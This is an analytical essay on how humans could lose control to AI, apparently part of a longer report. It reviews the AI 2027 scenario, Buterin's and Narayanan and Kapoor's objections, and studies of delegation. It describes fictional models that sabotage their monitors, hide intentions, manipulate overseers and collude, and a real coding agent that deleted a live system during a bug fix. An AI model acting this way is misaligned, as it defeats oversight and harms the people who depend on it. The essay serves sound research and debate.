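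People could also keep legal authority without real power. British tax officials still work for "His Majesty's" Revenue and Customs, but the King does not set tax rates. British monarchs lost their power through open conflict, though. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The precedent therefore suggests that formal authority can become empty, but not that this would happen without anyone noticing or resisting.

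### Could the people in charge stop it?

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and these leaders would hear about the danger in time if their AIs were honest. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He guesses that a scenario in which researchers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

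If a few dozen people kept power, that would not count as loss of control in the sense used here, though it might feel much the same to everyone else.

Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about twenty frontier companies and several rival blocs compete. People prefer flattering AIs and treat warnings as attacks from political opponents. Countries cannot verify one another's AIs because none will let a rival's system inspect its training data. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely. It requires AI that is misaligned enough to waste people's resources but not enough to seek power, and he doubts that AI would stay that way once millions of AIs were working on alignment.

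Regulators have also stopped harmful competition before. In nineteenth-century Britain, mill owners who worked children for long hours could undercut those who did not, until the Factory Acts limited the hours for everyone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits across countries on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists measures that voters could demand for AI, such as keeping it out of critical sectors or letting AI-run companies grow only if they have a good record.

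Similar rules on AI would be harder to keep in place. Mills could run without children, and industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a country that restricted AI late might have to give up much of its income. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of control.

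Military competition is even harder to restrain, since a slow army may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Rivals might agree to this out of self-interest, because each is safer if a human on the other side can refuse to fire, but they would still need a way to verify compliance.

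Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who lose jobs and influence would organise and fight back, perhaps before AI was capable enough to replace them. Governments and company leaders called for limits within months of the Hugging Face break-in, which supports this objection. But the break-in was sudden and frightening. A gradual loss of influence might never produce such an event, and people who were getting richer might have little wish to protest.

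### What people already delegate

The best measurements so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even so, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of these cases daily.

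Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and seem to have sent its words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people leaving feedback may also have changed.

Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. A developer that competes by training its models to please users may therefore make them more likely to take over users' decisions. The ratings also give reason to doubt that customers will stop using such models.

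For companies, the evidence is mostly expert opinion and individual incidents. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and investigation. They conclude that as agents prove useful, staff check the agents' work less carefully and gradually give them more authority without meaning to. They also describe a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

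Delegation has gone further in AI research, as OpenAI's figures on its agents' tasks show. There is less evidence of it in government. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but that involves much less delegation than letting AI decide policy.

### What would count as lost control

People can delegate decisions to AI without losing control. Davidson points out that a well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people and get them more of what they want. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, these people would still be in control as long as they could also change their goals and have the AI follow the new ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

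Most proposed measurements track dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, its share of major company decisions and the complexity of new laws. Bollinger and colleagues would also look at budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings, which outsiders can often read. These figures could give early warning, but a high number would not show whether people could still change course. Finding that out requires seeing what happens when they try to.

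| | Heavy dependence | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | AI makes most major decisions | Directors order a change, but the company cannot make it and survive |
| Government | AI drafts most laws | Voters elect a government to restrict AI, and it finds that it cannot |
| Research | AI runs most experiments | Nobody can check the results without relying on the same AI |
| Armed forces | AI chooses most targets | Commanders cannot call off an attack in time |

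Institutions could test for these signs. A company or ministry could run without its AI for a day, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. It could also order a change of policy and see whether its AI systems carry it out. If only one company ran without its AI, it would lose a day's business to its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require everyone to do it.

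## The AI 2027 scenario and the case that it is too pessimistic

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* combines gradual and sudden loss of control. People hand an AI system more and more decisions because it is useful, while the system secretly works against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It has a "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control.

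Such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks specific claims are worth working through even when each is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, all ten have about an 11% chance of happening. The ending could be much more likely, because other steps could also lead to it.

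### How each safeguard fails in the story

The fictional American company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It uses its models to speed up its own research, and the scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI. Total progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it comes from adding computing power, which AI does not speed up.

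| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain's security could not stop a foreign state |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals the model |
| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, then 10 | Researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | It works against OpenBrain, which catches it but keeps using it |
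| November 2027 | Agent-5 | | It sabotages the system that monitors it |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public because the model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, but the company puts thousands of copies to work on the next model. In September 2027, Agent-3, which monitors the newer Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment research, as if it had been using its abilities for sabotage. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

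In AI 2027, governments learn too little about OpenBrain's models, and learn it too late. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so British officials see nothing. When a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo in October, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A month later, China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he rejects the offer.

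Rival developers don't prevent loss of control either. American cyberattacks do little damage to DeepCent, which has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. In 2028, DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. The two AIs later design a joint successor, which both governments accept as part of a peace agreement. Wei Dai described this kind of merger in 2008.

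In AI 2027, people make most of the decisive mistakes while they can still stop. One changed vote would have tied the committee. They last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, when they could probably still switch Agent-5 off. The scenario therefore illustrates the claim that safeguards adopted after the threshold come too late, but gives no reason to think people cannot stop before it.

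The scenario also depends less on superhuman planning than it might seem. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, the officials who trust it already want to win the race, and nothing bad has happened yet.

### How the dates have moved

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that could do all of a company's programming, but their median estimates were later, with Lifland's at 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Progress has since sped up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers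 than stop using AI to program, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the AI Futures Project put the actual pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

One of the project's methods assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. But he thinks *u* could be as low as 1.04 today, in which case *u* − 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes about 44 months. Much of the forecast therefore depends on how much AI helps programmers now, which nobody has measured well.

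These forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. They leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might impose, so they can't show whether institutions will react in time.

### Buterin's reply: defences would improve too

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to the scenario in July 2025. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints it with Kokotajlo's comments. Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029.

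In the race ending, the AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases and then triggers them all at once. Buterin thinks several defences could make this fail. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number to one or less, and outbreaks would die out. Constant checks of the environment for unfamiliar viruses would also make a secret release difficult.

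These numbers hold only if everyone has the defences. Suppose each one reaches only half of the places or people where the disease spreads. Cleaner air then cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of its old level. The other two factors fall to 1.5 and 1.2, and the combined factor is about 2.9 instead of 18. A measles patient would still infect four to six people. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit filters and sensors in buildings.

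He is also optimistic about computer security. An AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers at first, but developers can use the same AI to find the flaws before releasing a program. To resist manipulation, people would need AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If the important decisions all come within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key company staff to have such advisers.

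Buterin argues that a good chance of failure would deter an AI that already held a comfortable position, though he does not promise that humans would win. He says his defences would work only if local bodies run physical security, the AI cannot hack all of them at once, and it does not persuade people that defences are pointless.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo's main answer is that the second-strongest AI in the race ending is misaligned too. The companies that might have built filters, scanners and loyal advisers have merged with OpenBrain, gone out of business or come to depend on its models. An AI planning an attack could neglect the defences that would stop it while working hard on all the others.

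Tom Davidson thinks people might notice this. OpenBrain could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and check whether the AI had left out any good ideas. Kokotajlo doubts that the company would act on the result. He says people who fear concentrated power can already list reforms that OpenAI has not made, but they disagree about whether this shows bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replies that pressure from all of OpenBrain would be much stronger than pressure from a few outside critics. Kokotajlo accepts that, but says he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI.

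Yudkowsky objects by asking why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace with harmful AI, nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions appeared.

Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more time for defences, and he expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in the scenario. He would also be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. The first condition currently holds, since Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading puts the top companies zero to two months apart. He thinks the second is unlikely in a close race, because he expects alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

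The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of Buterin's argument. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face's defenders used AI, but could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models against the intruders and had to rely on Chinese ones. Nvidia then founded an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share defensive tools. The episode supports Buterin's view, which Kokotajlo shares, that it is risky to treat openly available models only as a danger. It also shows that defenders may lack access to the best AI even when it exists and its makers mean well.

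Even if Buterin were completely right about disease, that would not keep humans in control. In the scenario, people lose control around the end of 2027, and the attack comes in 2030. By then the AI runs both countries' armies and much of their industry. As Kokotajlo points out, a country such as France would have to defeat those armies, and clean air would not help it do that. Loyal advisers for politicians matter more, because they could change the decisions made in 2027.

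### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scenario's starting point. Their 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will take decades. Progress in AI laboratories speeds up only the first of the three stages they distinguish, which are inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products well.

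Electricity is their main historical example. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines. Early AI adoption has followed a similar pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

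AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a system without being cleverer than it. Engineers already give programs only the access they need, record what they do and build in automatic stops. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators brought in new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These work even if nobody can predict what a trading program will do next. This argument directly challenges premise 4, since a simple limit can hold against a better planner if the planner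 cannot disable it.

Since some failures will happen anyway, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

They returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which opposes measures such as restricting which models companies may release. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, its three objections are that such measures punish harms that have not happened, restrict people who would not be responsible for them, and bypass the normal ways of making law. The essay does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two months later.

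Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable when people can repair the damage, but it works badly for loss of control, which by definition people have no clear way to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think drastic measures would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and a halt lasting decades would be very expensive if they are right.

The break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because OpenAI's worst lapses were ordinary security mistakes with ordinary remedies. However, the slow adoption they describe protects only those who can choose whether to use a tool, and Hugging Face never adopted the agents that attacked it. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals do, and no regulator has to approve each use. Slow adoption therefore restrains AI least inside the AI companies, where the scenario begins.

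### Why informed people disagree

Kokotajlo accepts that most offices change slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve suddenly. They can agree on the facts about the present, but they disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up enough to matter before the rest of the economy has adapted. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow start does not settle whether AI will resemble earlier technologies, because a technology can spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike them.

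More discussion may not resolve this disagreement. In a 2024 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics spend weeks debating people who were worried about AI. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups thought AI would probably become more capable than humans by then, so they disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.

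### The scenario and events up to December 2026

| | In the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| First major public warning | A leaked memo in October 2027 | The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 |
| What the misaligned AI does | Hides and waits for more responsibility | Attacks noisily to pass a test |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China | Starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No known merger |
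| Compute for leading models | 10²⁷ FLOP or more | Under 10²⁶ for most of Anthropic's 2026 models |
| AI reasoning | Unreadable to humans from March 2027 | Readable enough for investigators to reconstruct the July attack |

The scenario's biggest omission is an early, clumsy accident. Agent-4 does not try to escape because it expects to gain more by waiting, so the only evidence people have is ambiguous laboratory results. Real agents caused public incidents long before they could plan that well, and institutions responded with a lawsuit, international calls for human control, a safety accord between companies and a temporary pause in OpenAI's most advanced training. In the scenario, American politicians and foreign leaders demand a halt only after the leak in October 2027, when Agent-4 already does most of OpenBrain's research.

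Another hopeful difference from the AI 2027 scenario is that AI reasoning is readable. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. Pachocki expects monitors that read this reasoning to become less reliable, so the advantage may not last.

The scenario was right about several weaknesses. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expected AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. The gap that leaves British officials uninformed in the scenario resembles the EU AI Act's exemption for models that are not yet on the market. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents could go unreported and gives two more examples from May and June 2026 that came to light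 only later. Security is, if anything, worse than the scenario assumed. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same security rating, because they are not secure against their own agents.

The scenario also described the pressure to continue, and OpenAI showed it by hurrying back to testing after agents had taken over its software store. Trump's rejection of international rules resembles the fictional president's answer to China. Institutions have reacted earlier than the scenario predicted, but none of their responses so far puts a binding limit on training, which would have changed its ending.

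Training runs smaller than the scenario assumed make the outlook worse, because they leave less time for a treaty based on compute to work.

### Which objections hold after the threshold

Some of these objections are only reasons to expect the threshold later. They include Buterin's own doubts about the dates, the slower pace that the AI Futures Project measured, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea. If these objections are right, people have more time, but they don't show that people will be safe once AI plans better than institutions. The evidence of 2026 has also weakened them, since the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates earlier.

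The objection that institutions adapt is strong for the period before AI plans better than humans, as the past six months suggest. It mostly fails after that, because institutions adapt to dangers they can see. The July agents caused a scandal because they were careless. A system like Agent-4 would give nobody a reason to hold a hearing, and in AI 2027, Agent-5 ensures that the oversight committee sees only reassuring evidence.

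Slow adoption could still help after the threshold if people keep AI out of armies, power grids and government offices. But frightened governments can reverse that choice. In the scenario, military procurement rules slow OpenBrain down in 2026, but generals accept AI weapons two years later because they think China is building them.

Loyal advisers would work after the threshold only if somebody had an aligned AI that was almost as capable as the misaligned one and independent of it. The close race between companies makes the capability condition easier to meet. Independence is harder to achieve because companies train their models in similar ways.

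Defences that don't rely on a clever operator hold up best against a better planner. Clean air, offline backups, software proved correct and programs with very limited access all work the same way whoever attacks. They count against premise 3, that people or AIs run every safeguard. Such a planner can still look for a way round them, for example by persuading someone to grant it more access, but that takes more work and risk. These defences would probably save lives and could delay a takeover, but they would not return control to people who had already given it away.

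They also have to be in place before an AI can influence who builds them. Governments would therefore have to pay for them while the danger was still in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour this kind of spending, discuss in their May essay why governments have been so reluctant.
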